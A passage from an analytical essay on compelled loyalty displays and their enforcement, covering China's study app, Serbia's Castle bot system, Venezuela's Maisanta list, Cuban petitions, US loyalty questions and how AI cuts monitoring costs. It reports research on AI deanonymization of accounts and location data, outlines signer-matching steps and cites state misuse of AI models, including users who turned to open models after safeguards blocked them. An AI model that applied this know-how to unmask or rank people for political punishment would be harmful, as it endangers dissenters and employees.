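Penalties varied, and the evidence is weakest for the harshest ones. Bitter Winter reported that local governments used the scores to decide public-sector promotions, and that ordinary citizens with low scores could lose welfare benefits. If that was common, poor people's incomes depended on using the app. AFP reported much milder pressure. An employee at a state media company posted her scores on the messaging service WeChat because she was in line for a promotion and wanted her bosses to see that she had "the right mindset".

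Rankings can make a compelled display more burdensome without anyone issuing a stricter order. One user in the Actipedia account said that 30 points a day would put them at the bottom of their party branch, and that colleagues competed so eagerly that the user felt obliged to aim for all 66. Suppose a branch secretary speaks only to the three lowest scorers out of thirty. Each member then has a reason to score a little more than the others, and if enough of them do, the score needed to stay out of the bottom three rises until it reaches the daily limit. Nearly everyone then has the same score, so the secretary learns nothing from the ranking.

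Some users earned the points with scripts that opened articles, kept videos playing and answered quiz questions while the user did something else. Programmers shared several of these scripts for free on the code-sharing site GitHub. Timing how long a page stayed open did little to detect them, because a script can leave a page open for two minutes as easily as a person can. The app then recorded a good score under the user's name and the right date, even though nobody had read the material.

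A script lowers e, the burden of complying, from perhaps an hour a day to the few minutes it takes to set up. Even a mild penalty is then enough to make people keep their scores up, though it doesn't make them study. The app's operators could look for suspicious patterns, such as a user who starts at exactly 6:00 every morning and never pauses. A branch secretary could ask members at a meeting what yesterday's article was about. Cheating would be harder at the meeting, but asking takes up the secretary's time, which the app was supposed to save.

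Later party platforms are harder to avoid because members also use them for other tasks. The University of Cologne's *The iron fist in a digital glove* (2025) describes apps that combine lectures, quizzes and leaderboards with routine administrative tasks such as paying party fees. A member who deleted such an app to escape the quizzes would also lose a convenient way to pay fees.

### Serbia's Castle

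The Serbian Progressive Party, which supports President Aleksandar Vučić, gave its online activists something to do in public. Serbians call these activists "bots", although they are people. Many used a web-based system called Castle, which the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) described in 2020 in an investigation that the media site Cenzolovka carries as *The Castle*. A working day went roughly as follows:

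1. The activist logged on and waited for instructions. On 2 August the task was to shoot down criticism of a television appearance Vučić had made the day before.
2. The activist commented, liked, retweeted or shared as instructed.
3. Castle recorded the activity and awarded points according to how busy the activist had been.
4. A daily performance report listed each user's name, municipality and activity.

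The municipality column would let the party judge its local organisers as well as individual activists. If a town has forty names and hardly any comments, its organiser is either idle or exaggerating, like the Mexican brokers whose polling stations returned too few votes.

In spring 2020 Twitter removed 8,558 accounts that it said were promoting the party and its leader, according to RFE/RL. In *Fighting Like a Lion for Serbia* (2020), Daniel Bush of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online manipulation, counted more than 43 million tweets from these accounts. The accounts cheered for Vučić, attacked his opponents and boosted other people's posts that did the same.

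The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, counts 37.8 million tweets in the released data, of which 32.5 million, or 86 percent, were retweets. Accounts averaged about 3,800 retweets and 620 other tweets each. A retweet repeats someone else's words exactly, so a party that has chosen the original does not need to read the copies. The network may have relied on retweets because they take a second to make, or because they spread the party's messages well. Whatever the reason, software like Castle can check retweets more completely than other kinds of post.

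The Twitter data do not show how many people were involved, since one person can run several accounts, or who was acting under pressure. They cover only Twitter, but the party was also active on news sites. In 2019 the Center for Investigative Journalism of Serbia reported that party activists had been able to use an app called VotR2 to add thousands of "pluses" and "minuses" to readers' comments on two popular sites (CINS's *Serbian Progressive Party Bots Had Access to Kurir and Espreso Websites* (2019)). If one activist can add a thousand pluses, the party cannot tell from the total how many people took part. It would need a record of who used the app.

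More names came out in 2023. Global Voices' *Serbian ruling party troll farm leak revealed identities of over 14,500 'bots'* (2023) describes a published list that sorted people into three groups. "Super specials" attacked the party's opponents and spread falsehoods about them, "fans" praised the government, and "haters" commented on every story in the independent media. Kosanović, Subotić and Janjić (2023), writing for the fact-checking network SEE Check, give a much lower figure, 3,162 people, based on a table they examined, so the size of the operation remains uncertain.

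The haters show why judging content is harder than measuring praise. Dragan Vidaković, who commented on the list for Global Voices, said the haters often opened with lines like "I am not a supporter of Vučić, but these…" or declared that all politicians were the same. Their job was to discourage politically neutral readers. A program that scored comments for warmth towards the president would mark these activists as lukewarm or disloyal for following their instructions. A human supervisor who knew the assignment would not make that mistake, and a language model given the day's instructions might not either.

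Counting likes and shares also let some activists choose the mildest form of obedience. Kosanović and colleagues describe a man with a graduate degree who was qualified for the job he had been given. He liked and shared the party's content on four platforms but did not argue with other users. When the party asked him to be more aggressive, he refused, and a central system continued to score his likes and shares. If the score had depended on tone, he would have had to attack people or accept a lower score.

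It is less certain that Castle's users were compelled. Veridica's *Complementary Efforts of Serbian and Russian Bot Networks*, an opinion article, describes teachers and employees of municipalities and state-owned firms who received daily posting tasks. Public employees with a daily quota have an obvious reason to worry about their jobs. But BIRN could not establish whether Castle's points led to any reward, and a party can also keep score of enthusiastic volunteers. According to Meta.mk, the party answered the 2023 leak with an online campaign called "Yes, I am a SPP-bot!" Some who joined were no doubt proud of their work, but a teacher whose head teacher was watching could have seen joining as another assigned task.

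### Looking for hostile messages in US agencies

In the United States, the best-known report of AI monitoring employees' words concerns criticism rather than praise. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* cited two people who said officials appointed by President Trump had told Environmental Protection Agency managers that AI was monitoring staff communications, including the chat and meeting software Microsoft Teams. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, was behind the monitoring. A third source said, "We have been told they are looking for anti-Trump or anti-Musk language."

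If the report is accurate, this was a search for forbidden speech, which falls outside the definition of a compelled display of loyalty because a chemist who wrote only about water samples would have passed. The task also needs a language model more clearly than anything in Castle does. Searching for "Trump" in an environmental agency's messages would return thousands of routine references to his orders and miss a sarcastic remark that did not name him.

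If the software gave every employee a score for alignment, an employee who never mentioned the president might do badly, and silence would no longer be safe. In March 2026 Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports civil servants, asked the EPA for any AI-generated reports that rated employees on "ideological neutrality", "agency alignment" or similar measures. PEER (2026) had no copy of such a report and was asking whether any existed.

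It is unclear whether any monitoring took place. Reuters could not confirm it, and its sources were relaying what officials had told managers. *DOGE Goons Using Musk's AI to Loyalty Test Neutral Civil Servants* quotes an EPA statement to The Daily Beast that called the report "categorically false". The EPA said it was not monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings or calendar entries, a list that omits written chat messages, where hostile language would be easiest to find. The agency also said it was not using AI in making personnel decisions with DOGE, but it did not directly tell Reuters whether it was using AI to watch its staff. When PEER filed its requests eleven months later, the EPA had still not explained in detail how it used the technology.

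One manager reportedly told staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." The warning could have worked without any software, because staff who believed it were in the same position as the Argentines who thought parties could discover their votes. The employment lawyer Sarah Block explained to Ivanova (2025), in *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment*, that punishing someone on these grounds would be illegal, but this may not have reassured employees who had just watched mass dismissals.

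### The federal hiring essay

In its hiring plan of May 2025, the Trump administration asked job applicants to express support instead of searching for their criticism. It added four essays of up to 200 words each to applications for most permanent federal jobs. The third asked how the applicant would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities in this role", and applicants had to name one or two orders or initiatives that mattered to them. More than 70,000 job postings included the question, according to the unions' lawyers (Santizo (2026), *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants*).

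On paper, answers were optional under guidance that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, gave agencies in June 2025. OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that agencies must not score the answers or use them as "an ideological litmus test". In spring 2026 OPM clarified that agencies had to ask the questions for jobs at most grades, but had to let applicants submit the form without answering them.

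An empty box was still easy to see, because the hiring manager received the answers with the rest of the application. Agency leaders then read the answers of the candidates the manager recommended. A leader choosing between two good engineers could, without giving a reason, prefer one who had written warmly about an executive order to one who had written nothing. Applicants could not know whether this would happen.

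The essay only partly meets the rest of the definition. Its audience was a few officials, so it was less public than a rally or a post. An applicant could also choose an uncontroversial order and describe dryly how it applied to the job, which is closer to showing competence than loyalty. The applicant stood to lose a chance at a job, so the pressure resembles patronage more than coercion. But when the law reserves a career post for the best-qualified candidate, an applicant could fairly claim to be entitled to that chance.

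Unlike likes and retweets, an essay is useless to a patron until someone reads it. OPM left the reading to people, who had to read only the applications that reached them. It also required applicants to certify that they had used their own words, without help from a consultant or AI, which is difficult to check.

Three unions sued in November 2025. Bracken (2026) reported in *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* that on 11 September 2026 Judge George O'Toole Jr. of the federal district court in Massachusetts ordered agencies to stop using the question until further notice. He found that the unions were likely to show that the government had no legitimate interest in asking civil service applicants about their political beliefs. He also accepted that one federal worker had "reasonably understood" the question as a demand for her personal political views.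 OPM's assurances about scoring had not removed that harm.

The order is temporary while the case continues, so it does not settle whether the question was lawful. Two weeks later, OPM introduced a replacement that asks less about applicants' politics and more about their ability to follow instructions (Wagner, *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers*, 2026). The judge concluded that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had (Wagner, *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*, 2026). An official filling a post from those earlier applications can therefore still see who praised an executive order and who left the box empty.

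## Checking signatures and keeping lists

An old job application stays useful to an official because the applicant's name is on it. A petition also carries names, and it is easier to use because everyone signs the same text, so nobody has to judge what a signer meant. Signers also usually add an identity number or address, which a clerk can compare with a payroll or benefit roll years later. In 2003, while Venezuelans were deciding whether to sign a petition to remove President Hugo Chávez, a billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the billboard and measures the harm signers later suffered.

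Petitions to force a referendum or put a candidate on the ballot carry an additional risk because they give the state the signers' names. Election officials legitimately need the names to check that the signers are real voters, but the state can then use them for other purposes.

### The Maisanta list

Venezuela's 1999 constitution lets voters recall an elected official after half the term if 20 percent of registered voters request a vote. Chávez's opponents collected signatures three times. The Supreme Court blocked the first attempt, a 2002 petition for a non-binding vote. About 2.8 million people signed a second petition on a single day in February 2003, but the electoral council rejected it because they had signed before the midpoint of the president's term. For the third petition, the council itself ran 2,700 signing stations over four days from 28 November, and nearly 3.5 million people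 signed.

Chávez had warned on television that signers' names would be "registered for history", along with their identity numbers and fingerprints. In January 2004 he authorised Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported him, to copy the forms. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in *Case of San Miguel Sosa et al. v. Venezuela* (2018), Tascón set up a website where anyone could enter an identity number and see whether its holder had signed. He said it would help people discover whether the opposition had forged their signatures. Human Rights Watch's *Political Discrimination* accepts that publishing a petition can make the process more transparent, and objects only to what officials did with the names.

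Chávez's supporters then built Maisanta, a program that covered all 12.4 million registered voters. Entering an identity number showed the person's name, birth date and address, whether they had signed the third petition, and whether they took part in several government social programmes. Somebody had evidently merged the electoral roll with welfare records. Hsieh and colleagues date the program to spring 2004, while Human Rights Watch dates it to the 2005 congressional elections. Street vendors later sold copies on CD.

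At FOGADE, a government banking agency, some employees and a senior personnel official circulated a list of more than 500 staff. Each name had a handwritten number, from 1 for a hard-line Chávez supporter to 6 for the radical opposition, and a letter showing whether the person had signed. The agency dismissed more than 80 people, all of whom the list had ranked as opponents, according to former employees. Elsewhere, a cooperative lost a contract for school uniforms after officials checked its members' "signature status". A state agency stopped giving a 98-year-old woman medicines she had long received, and an official told her family it was because she had signed.

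The National Border Council had 22 employees. Four of them were on the list as signers, and all four received dismissal letters. The council's executive secretary told the press that this was a coincidence. If the council had picked four employees at random, the chance of picking those four would have been one in 7,315. Rocío San Miguel, a lawyer and one of the four, had recorded a phone call in which the executive secretary objected to her signing "a petition to recall the guy who is paying you".

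Weak job protection made signers easier to punish. San Miguel's contract let the council dismiss her with a month's notice. Shortly before the dismissals at FOGADE, its president declared all the staff political appointees, although a court later ordered the agency to take several of them back. *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* (Wagner, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which seven former employees of the US Environmental Protection Agency say the agency singled them out among the signers of an open letter of dissent because they had fewer civil service protections.

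### What signing cost

To find out how much signers suffered on average, Hsieh and colleagues linked the petition data to Venezuela's household survey, which asks a representative sample about work and income. They matched people by sex, birth date and parish, which has about 25,000 inhabitants on average. This combination was unique for 97 percent of the people in the survey. The matching gave them the signing choices of 145,937 people interviewed between 1997 and 2006. An official with identity numbers could have matched people far more easily.

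Before the petitions, signers earned about 9.5 percent more than other voters, partly because they were older and better educated. Comparing incomes only afterwards could have hidden any punishment, so the researchers tracked the earnings gap over time. It stayed roughly steady until 2004, when Chávez won the recall vote and the software spread through government offices. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to non-signers'. Their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points in the 2009 version of the study and by 1.3 points in the final version, which Hsieh and colleagues published in 2011. Signers also became about a tenth less likely to work in the public sector.

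The best evidence that the list caused these losses is that Maisanta recorded only the third petition. The table shows how signers' earnings changed relative to non-signers', with 1997–2002 as the baseline.

| Petitions signed | 2003–04 | 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|
| First or second only | +3% | +1% |
| Third | −3% | −9% |

People who had signed only the earlier petitions did not lose income, although their names had also been on the internet for a time. Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether broader economic changes had lowered earnings for the kinds of people who signed. Among non-signers, they found no significant fall in earnings for the better educated or for workers in occupations and industries where signers were common.

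The two groups of signers had already begun to diverge in 2003–04, when Maisanta was at most newly available. Tascón's website may explain some of this, since it listed the third petition's signers for much of 2004. The state oil company's dismissal of more than 18,000 employees after a strike that began in December 2002 may also have contributed, if many of those strikers signed. People who signed the third petition, despite the threats, may also have been more determined opponents, and some may have left state jobs by choice. Part of the gap could come from loyal non-signers getting better jobs. The evidence that officials punished signers is strong, but the 5 percent figure is a less certain measure of how much.

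That figure is an average, so it combines the chance of punishment with its severity. If one signer in ten lost half their income and the rest lost nothing, the average would be the same as if every signer lost a twentieth. The dismissals at FOGADE suggest that the losses fell heavily on some people and spared many others. Of the 1,248 people the researchers surveyed in 2008, 13 percent had changed jobs since 2002. About one in ten of these job changers, or only about 16 people, said politics had played a part.

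### Why Chávez could not bury the list

In April 2005 Chávez publicly told employers to "bury the Tascón list", but by then too many people had copies for him to recall it. In October 2007 a private supplier to the state oil company advertised for staff who were "not present on public lists at odds with the Government."

A former official of the ombudsman's office with more than 20 years of public service told the Inter-American Court that she had not been able to return to any public institution since her dismissal in 2004. She said that before looking at her credentials, they always asked whether she had signed the recall. A list that employers share can therefore keep a dismissed worker out of comparable jobs for years, which strengthens the threat of dismissal.

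Later officials could also use the memory of the list to frighten new signers. In 2016, after tax agency workers backed a recall of Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, the agency dismissed Mayela Rujano, who had worked there for 23 years. Her supervisor told her, "This is a second Tascón list," according to Human Rights Watch (2016). When Maduro's opponents attempted another recall in January 2022, a leader of the ruling party said the party would ask for the signers' names, the human rights group WOLA (2022) reported.

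### Petitions that people have to sign

Officials used Maisanta to find people who had signed, so someone who had stayed at home out of fear or indifference looked the same as a loyal supporter. A compelled petition for the government instead exposes everyone who did not sign, including people who forgot or were away. Maisanta also allowed a limited version of this, because it showed who had signed a rival petition to recall opposition legislators.

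In March 2015 President Obama declared Venezuela a security threat and imposed sanctions on seven officials. Maduro responded with a petition that aimed for 10 million signatures. His government claimed three million by 25 March, according to Reuters' *Venezuela collects 3 million anti-Obama signatures, foes denounce coercion* (2015). Green Left's *Venezuela* (2015) reports that he received 10 million fifteen days later, which would have required more than 450,000 new signatures a day.

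An official of the Venezuelan human rights group Provea told Hernandez of VICE News that state bodies and companies were harassing and even firing people who would not sign. In the best-documented case, a union officer told PanAm Post (2015) that the state firm Carbonorca dismissed Diego Carrero, a superintendent, after he refused to take part in the campaign. The World's *Venezuela’s Maduro is racing to collect 10 million signatures against Obama* (2016) describes his offence as objecting to the collection of signatures at work, so he may have been punished for refusing to help collect signatures as well as for not signing. Either way, he had objected openly, so the firm did not need a list to identify him.

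Cuba's Communist Party launched a signature drive called "My Signature for the Homeland" on 19 April 2026. By 1 May the government had announced 6,230,973 signatures. CiberCuba's *The Cuban regime asserts that 81% of those over 16 years old* (2026) reports the official claim that this was 81 percent of people aged 16 and over, which implies that roughly 1.5 million had not signed.

14ymedio's *The Observatory of Academic Freedom Denounces the “Coercion” in Universities* (2026) reports that hardly anyone came to the public signing tables in several Havana neighbourhoods. A state employee in Sancti Spíritus province said that companies were ordering staff to sign at places such as the library and the cultural centre. A manager who sent people there would still need the signature books, or some proof from each employee, to know who had obeyed. Most of the article's witnesses are anonymous, and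 14ymedio is critical of the government. But one university centre said on social media that defending the nation "also means teaching, serving, and signing when required".

CiberCuba's *Sign or request to unsubscribe* (2026) describes a leaked recording in which an armed forces official tells staff at CIMEX, a military-run company, that signing was "mandatory for everyone" and that those who disagreed should resign. Managers at other state companies reportedly had to get signatures from at least 80 percent of their employees. A ministry can check such a quota by counting signatures, but to enforce the rule at CIMEX it needs to know who signed. During an earlier drive in support of Venezuela, the education ministry required pupils to sign and threatened to label those who refused "counter-revolutionaries", according to CiberCuba's *"My signature for the Homeland," the regime's new mobilization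 in Cuba* (2026).

A quota also gives managers a reason to invent signatures. One Cuban woman wrote online, "They made up my signature." In the official book, even the identity number of the country's vice president, Salvador Valdés Mesa, has eight digits instead of eleven. An invented signature on a compelled petition makes someone who refused to sign look loyal, whereas in Venezuela it could make a loyal employee look like an opponent. Jorge Guerra, one of the four people dismissed by the border council, kept his job after insisting that someone had misused his identity card and promising to withdraw his name.

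### Catching forgeries and finding missing names

The Venezuelan electoral council's examination of the third petition shows how much work paper signatures require. The opposition delivered the forms on 19 December 2003, and the council announced its preliminary results on 2 March 2004:

| Result | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,832,493 | 59% |
| Doubtful because of similar handwriting | 876,017 | 28% |
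| Rejected under the rules for signatures and forms | 233,573 | 8% |
| Rejected after comparison with the electoral register | 143,930 | 5% |

Similar handwriting was a poor sign of forgery, because officials at the signing stations had often filled in people's details for them. The council eventually asked almost 1.2 million people to come back and confirm their signatures, and more than half did. San Miguel was among them, so she had to declare her opposition twice. An opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela* calls the process a stalling tactic, but argues that its biggest effect was to let the government digitize the list.

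If people sign online, a computer can do most of this work as each signature arrives:

1. The signer enters an identity number, and the system looks it up in the population register. It can immediately reject a number with too few digits, a dead person's number, or a birth date that does not match.
2. The system refuses a number that somebody has already used, which prevents duplicates.
3. It sends a code to the signer's registered phone or asks for a fingerprint, which makes forgery much harder.
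4. It marks the signer's number on the staff list or benefit roll. The numbers that remain unmarked belong to the people who have not signed.

The fourth step adds almost nothing to the cost, because marking the signers also produces the list of non-signers. A computer can check 10,000 employees almost as easily as ten, and if both lists contain identity numbers, an ordinary database can match them. The patron can also repeat the comparison years later with a different payroll, so people who sign or refuse today cannot know which future employer will see what they did.

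Digital signing would also take some discretion away from middle managers. A Cuban manager who fills a quota by forging a colleague's signature keeps her off the list of people who refused. If every signature required a code from the signer's phone, he would need her help to do this, and the ministry could see without asking him that she had not signed.

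## What AI adds to phones and databases

Checking signatures by identity number doesn't require AI, and neither did Khabarovsk's call log or United Russia's Geo-SMS. In all three cases the evidence arrives as numbers, and computers have compared numbers cheaply for decades.

AI adds to what phones and databases can do when the evidence is a sentence, a photograph or a recording, when people act under another name, or when someone has to talk to those who have not complied. The table shows the steps of a check, from the staff list to the penalty.

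| Stage | Ordinary software | What AI adds | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a person to a record | Compares identity, phone or staff numbers | Matches faces, misspelt names and accounts under other names | Confirming doubtful matches |
| Reading the evidence | Counts calls, scans, likes and shares | Interprets free text, photos and speech | Deciding what counts as loyal |
| Judging excuses | Looks up who is on leave | Reads doctors' notes and explanations | Settling disputes |
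| Following up | Sends everyone the same reminder | Holds a separate conversation with each person | Being someone the employee has to face on Monday |
| Reporting to superiors | Adds up totals by school or department | Writes summaries and answers questions about individuals | Acting on the report |
| Carrying out the penalty | Stops a payment or issues a fine | Very little | Dismissing, questioning or arresting someone |

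### Matching a person to a record

An employer usually knows its employees' names, phone numbers and faces, and can order them to declare their social media accounts. A database can then match the declared accounts to employees. But if a teacher praises the mayor under her own name and mocks him under another, the database won't show that both accounts are hers.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can name the person behind an account. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web using a summary of what each user had written. It named 226 people (67 percent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

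A personnel department would more likely start with a known employee and look for their account. In a second test, the researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those belonging to 987 people on LinkedIn. The system was set to answer only when it was very confident, so that 99 percent of its answers were right, and it found 45 percent of the accounts. An older method, which compared lists of employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1 percent.

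As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who have openly linked two accounts are probably easier to find than people who are hiding. Everyone in these tests also had an account to find. Many employees have no second account, and the system may wrongly assign one to them. If π is the share of employees who have a hidden account, the share of the system's answers that are right is

πh / (πh + πm + (1 − π)g)

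Suppose a department uses an AI system to look for hidden accounts among 10,000 teachers. The system finds half of the hidden accounts, matches 2 percent of the teachers who have one to somebody else's account, and assigns an account to 2 percent of the teachers who have none. If half of the teachers have a hidden account, 93 percent of the matches are right. If only one in twenty has one, the system produces 250 correct matches and 200 wrong ones, so 56 percent are right. The department can require more confidence before the system names a match, but the system will then find fewer accounts. In a test on Reddit users, researchers calculated that the system they tested could keep 90 percent of its answers right even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, but it would find only about 9 percent of the matches.

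Success also depends on how much people reveal. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews about work from public information about real people who had hosted question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. The best AI models, searching the web, identified 47 to 48 percent of these people. When Wen and Li tried the method on 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Some correct matches may have gone unverified, because nobody outside Anthropic has the list of names. Even so, the gap suggests that the method works much worse on ordinary people than on people who have publicised themselves.

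Anonymous writers are easier to identify in small groups. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested a method that matches anonymous AI conversations to earlier ones by known users. In a dataset with about 30 known users, the method identified 50 to 75 percent of them from at least one conversation. In another, with 500 to 1,500 known users, it identified at most about 10 percent. The two groups probably also wrote about different things, so size may not explain the whole gap. The tests allowed the method to mistake up to 10 percent of outsiders for a known user. That error rate is high for a head teacher trying to find out which of 30 colleagues wrote a rude comment, because a parent may have written it instead.

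AI can also identify phone owners from location data. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, simulated three weeks of location data around the real homes and workplaces of 43 Swiss volunteers. Their AI agents worked out where each phone was at night and during the working day, then searched directories, public registers and company websites. The agents named 19 of the 43 volunteers, 18 of them correctly, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per phone. In 2007, a researcher who looked up drivers' home addresses in an online phone directory named about 5 percent of 172 drivers. The new method still has trouble with large apartment blocks, where many people share an address. An employer with a staff list doesn't need it, but a party that bought location data from a rally could use it to find out who attended.

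### Reading the evidence

Before current AI, machines could find banned words but struggled when people avoided using them. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* describes how Chinese internet users wrote "river crab" for "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship that sounds the same in Chinese. They also turned criticism into pictures of text and flipped them upside down. Internet companies employed thousands of people to catch such tricks. According to The Insider, AI models now recognise sarcasm, read upside-down text and transcribe voice messages, and the companies need people mainly to train the systems and decide the most complex political cases.

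This kind of reading does not require the strongest models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who were working on a tool to monitor social media for calls to attend human rights protests. Their code mostly relied on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone could download and run without asking a foreign company for access.

A model's accuracy is harder to measure when it judges loyalty than when it matches names to accounts. An account either belongs to a person or doesn't, so matches can be checked against correct answers. But two officials may disagree about whether a comment is lukewarm, in which case the model can agree with at most one of them.

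Ballot photos are a simpler case. A model could save Khabarovsk's principals the work of reading the marks, spotting when several teachers had sent the same photo, and listing missing photos. It might detect a faked tick, but not a change made to the ballot after the photo, so the check would be faster without proving much more about the vote.

Cameras can extend attendance checks to people who offer no evidence that they came. The Insider reports that software from the Chinese company Watrix can recognise people by their walk, from behind and at up to 50 metres, with more than 90 percent accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people the software had to tell apart. Even if it held for a rally of 10,000 employees, the software could miss or misidentify up to 1,000 of them. In Russia, only about 7 percent of the country's 15 million video cameras were connected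 to AI in May 2026. This limits how well the state can follow someone across a city, but it matters less for compelled attendance, because an organiser can send everyone past one camera at the gate.

### Excuses, reminders and reports

A hospital's leave system shows which nurses were off sick on the day of a rally, but it cannot assess a nurse's written explanation that her son had a fever. A language model could read her message, check that a photographed doctor's note has the right date, and compare her explanation with her previous excuses. It could also flag nearly identical notes from forty nurses. The model could not determine whether her son was ill, and a nurse could use another model to write a more convincing excuse.

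AI could change reminders more than excuses. A chatbot could do much of the follow-up that Russia assigned to its mobilizers. It could write to 10,000 employees on Friday evening, ask when each person planned to vote, answer questions about the polling station and write again on Saturday to those who had not gone. It can also collect information through these conversations. Thees and colleagues expect that AI agents will soon contact people directly to confirm their identities.

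This may not get reluctant people to vote. Those who obey mainly to avoid conflict with management have no need to stay on good terms with a chatbot, so they may find it easier to ignore than a deputy head teacher who comes to their classroom. It would be harder to ignore if employees knew that the deputy head read the conversations.

Officials already use AI to prepare reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on campaigns to silence critics of the Communist Party. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), based on a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, says Chinese officials automated their daily intelligence reports and used Claude to query surveillance databases. Such queries, like digital signatures, could give middle managers less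 control over what their superiors know.

Building such a system can still go wrong. Russia's security service, the FSB, hired a company in Kazan to build Spider, a portal meant to collect news, identify opposition figures and forecast protests. According to The Insider, the developers could not make it work reliably or connect it to the FSB's closed network, so duty officers kept writing the daily summaries with their older tools.

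### Carrying out the penalty

Punishing people often takes more work than finding them. The ChatGPT user's reports described police in China arresting and questioning a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. They also described officers making false accusations to suspects' employers or landlords, and putting up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives. OpenAI could not confirm most of these accounts, but a language model could not do any of the jobs they describe. Dismissing a teacher also requires someone to sign the letter, find a replacement and perhaps defend the decision in court.

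Software can impose financial penalties with little human involvement. In Iran, according to The Insider, cameras linked to the national passport database identify women who appear in public without a headscarf. AI recognises the face, and ordinary software then issues fines, blocks bank accounts and sends court summonses without direct police involvement. A patron who controls a payroll or a benefit could link payments to a loyalty check in the same way, and would need an official only to set the rule and deal with complaints.

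Requiring an official to approve each penalty might not slow such a system much. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used by authorities in countries from the United States to China, including face recognition in Britain and Russia. One problem it identified was that users did not follow the rules for human oversight closely enough for the oversight to work.

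### The cost of reading 30 million posts

A government that expects a million employees to post something loyal every day would receive about 30 million posts a month. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 83,000 hours, the work of some 520 full-time clerks. They would cost about $417,000 a month at an assumed wage of $5 an hour, or about $1.7 million at $20 an hour.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each post takes 300 tokens, including the instructions and the verdict, the model must process 9 billion tokens. The Insider gives token prices of $4.40 for Chinese models and $25 for American ones, without stating the unit. Developers normally quote prices per million tokens, which would make the monthly bill $39,600 with the Chinese model and $225,000 with the American one. The real bill could be lower, because developers usually charge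 less for text that a model reads than for text it writes.

Clerks would have to work for 48 cents an hour to match the cost of the Chinese model, or $2.70 an hour to match the American one. In a poor country, the American model may therefore save only about half the cost of reading, while the Chinese model saves about nine-tenths.

Much of this saving doesn't require AI. If nine posts in ten are plain shares of the mayor's words, a simple program can count those and leave clerks only the 3 million posts in which people added something. Reading these would take about 8,300 hours and cost $42,000 at $5 an hour. The simple program would save $375,000, and replacing the remaining clerks with the Chinese model would save about $38,000 more. A government with a harsh penalty could also have about 21 clerks check a random 4 percent of all posts.

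The price of the model also leaves out several other costs.

| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading all posts, by clerks | 83,333 hours at $5 | $417,000 a month |
| Reading all posts, by the cheaper model | 9 billion tokens at $4.40 per million | $39,600 a month |
| Searching for hidden accounts | One million people at $1 to $4 | $1 million to $4 million, once |
| Reviewing posts wrongly marked as disloyal | 1% of posts, five minutes each at $5 an hour | $125,000 a month |

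At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, searching for hidden accounts would cost at least 25 times as much as a month of reading posts. Most patrons would do better to make employees declare their accounts and search for hidden ones only among a few suspects. Reviewing mistakes would cost about three times as much as the reading, although clerks would also misread some posts and have to deal with complaints. A government that ignored complaints would save the cost of these reviews.

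The cost of obtaining the posts is the hardest to estimate. A state that can order domestic platforms to hand over data may pay almost nothing. A school has no such power and cannot see private accounts, but it can require screenshots, as some Chinese employers did with the study app Xuexi Qiangguo. If each screenshot took a minute, a million employees sending 30 a month would spend 500,000 unpaid hours on them, six times as long as clerks would need to read them all.

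Access to data also matters more than the choice of model because a state can combine records it already holds. Sania and colleagues found that several of the features that made AI systems useful for repression had little to do with how capable the AI was. One was centralized administrative records, which officials could use for policing and political punishment.

### How governments already monitor individuals with AI

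The most direct evidence that AI replaces people in monitoring comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Axios's summary, a single Chinese intelligence office for religious affairs used an AI assistant for thousands of investigations a month, work previously done by "many teams of analysts". Chinese officials also had Claude rate how politically sensitive people's posts were and pick out candidates for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring of their movements and messages.

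In Mali, a consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that gathered data from mobile phone operators and compiled files on individuals. After Anthropic banned the account, the government ran the system on its own computers with other models. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Axios that other users had also moved to open models when the company's safeguards hindered them. This fits Wen and Li's finding that two of the five models best at naming interviewees were ones anyone could download.

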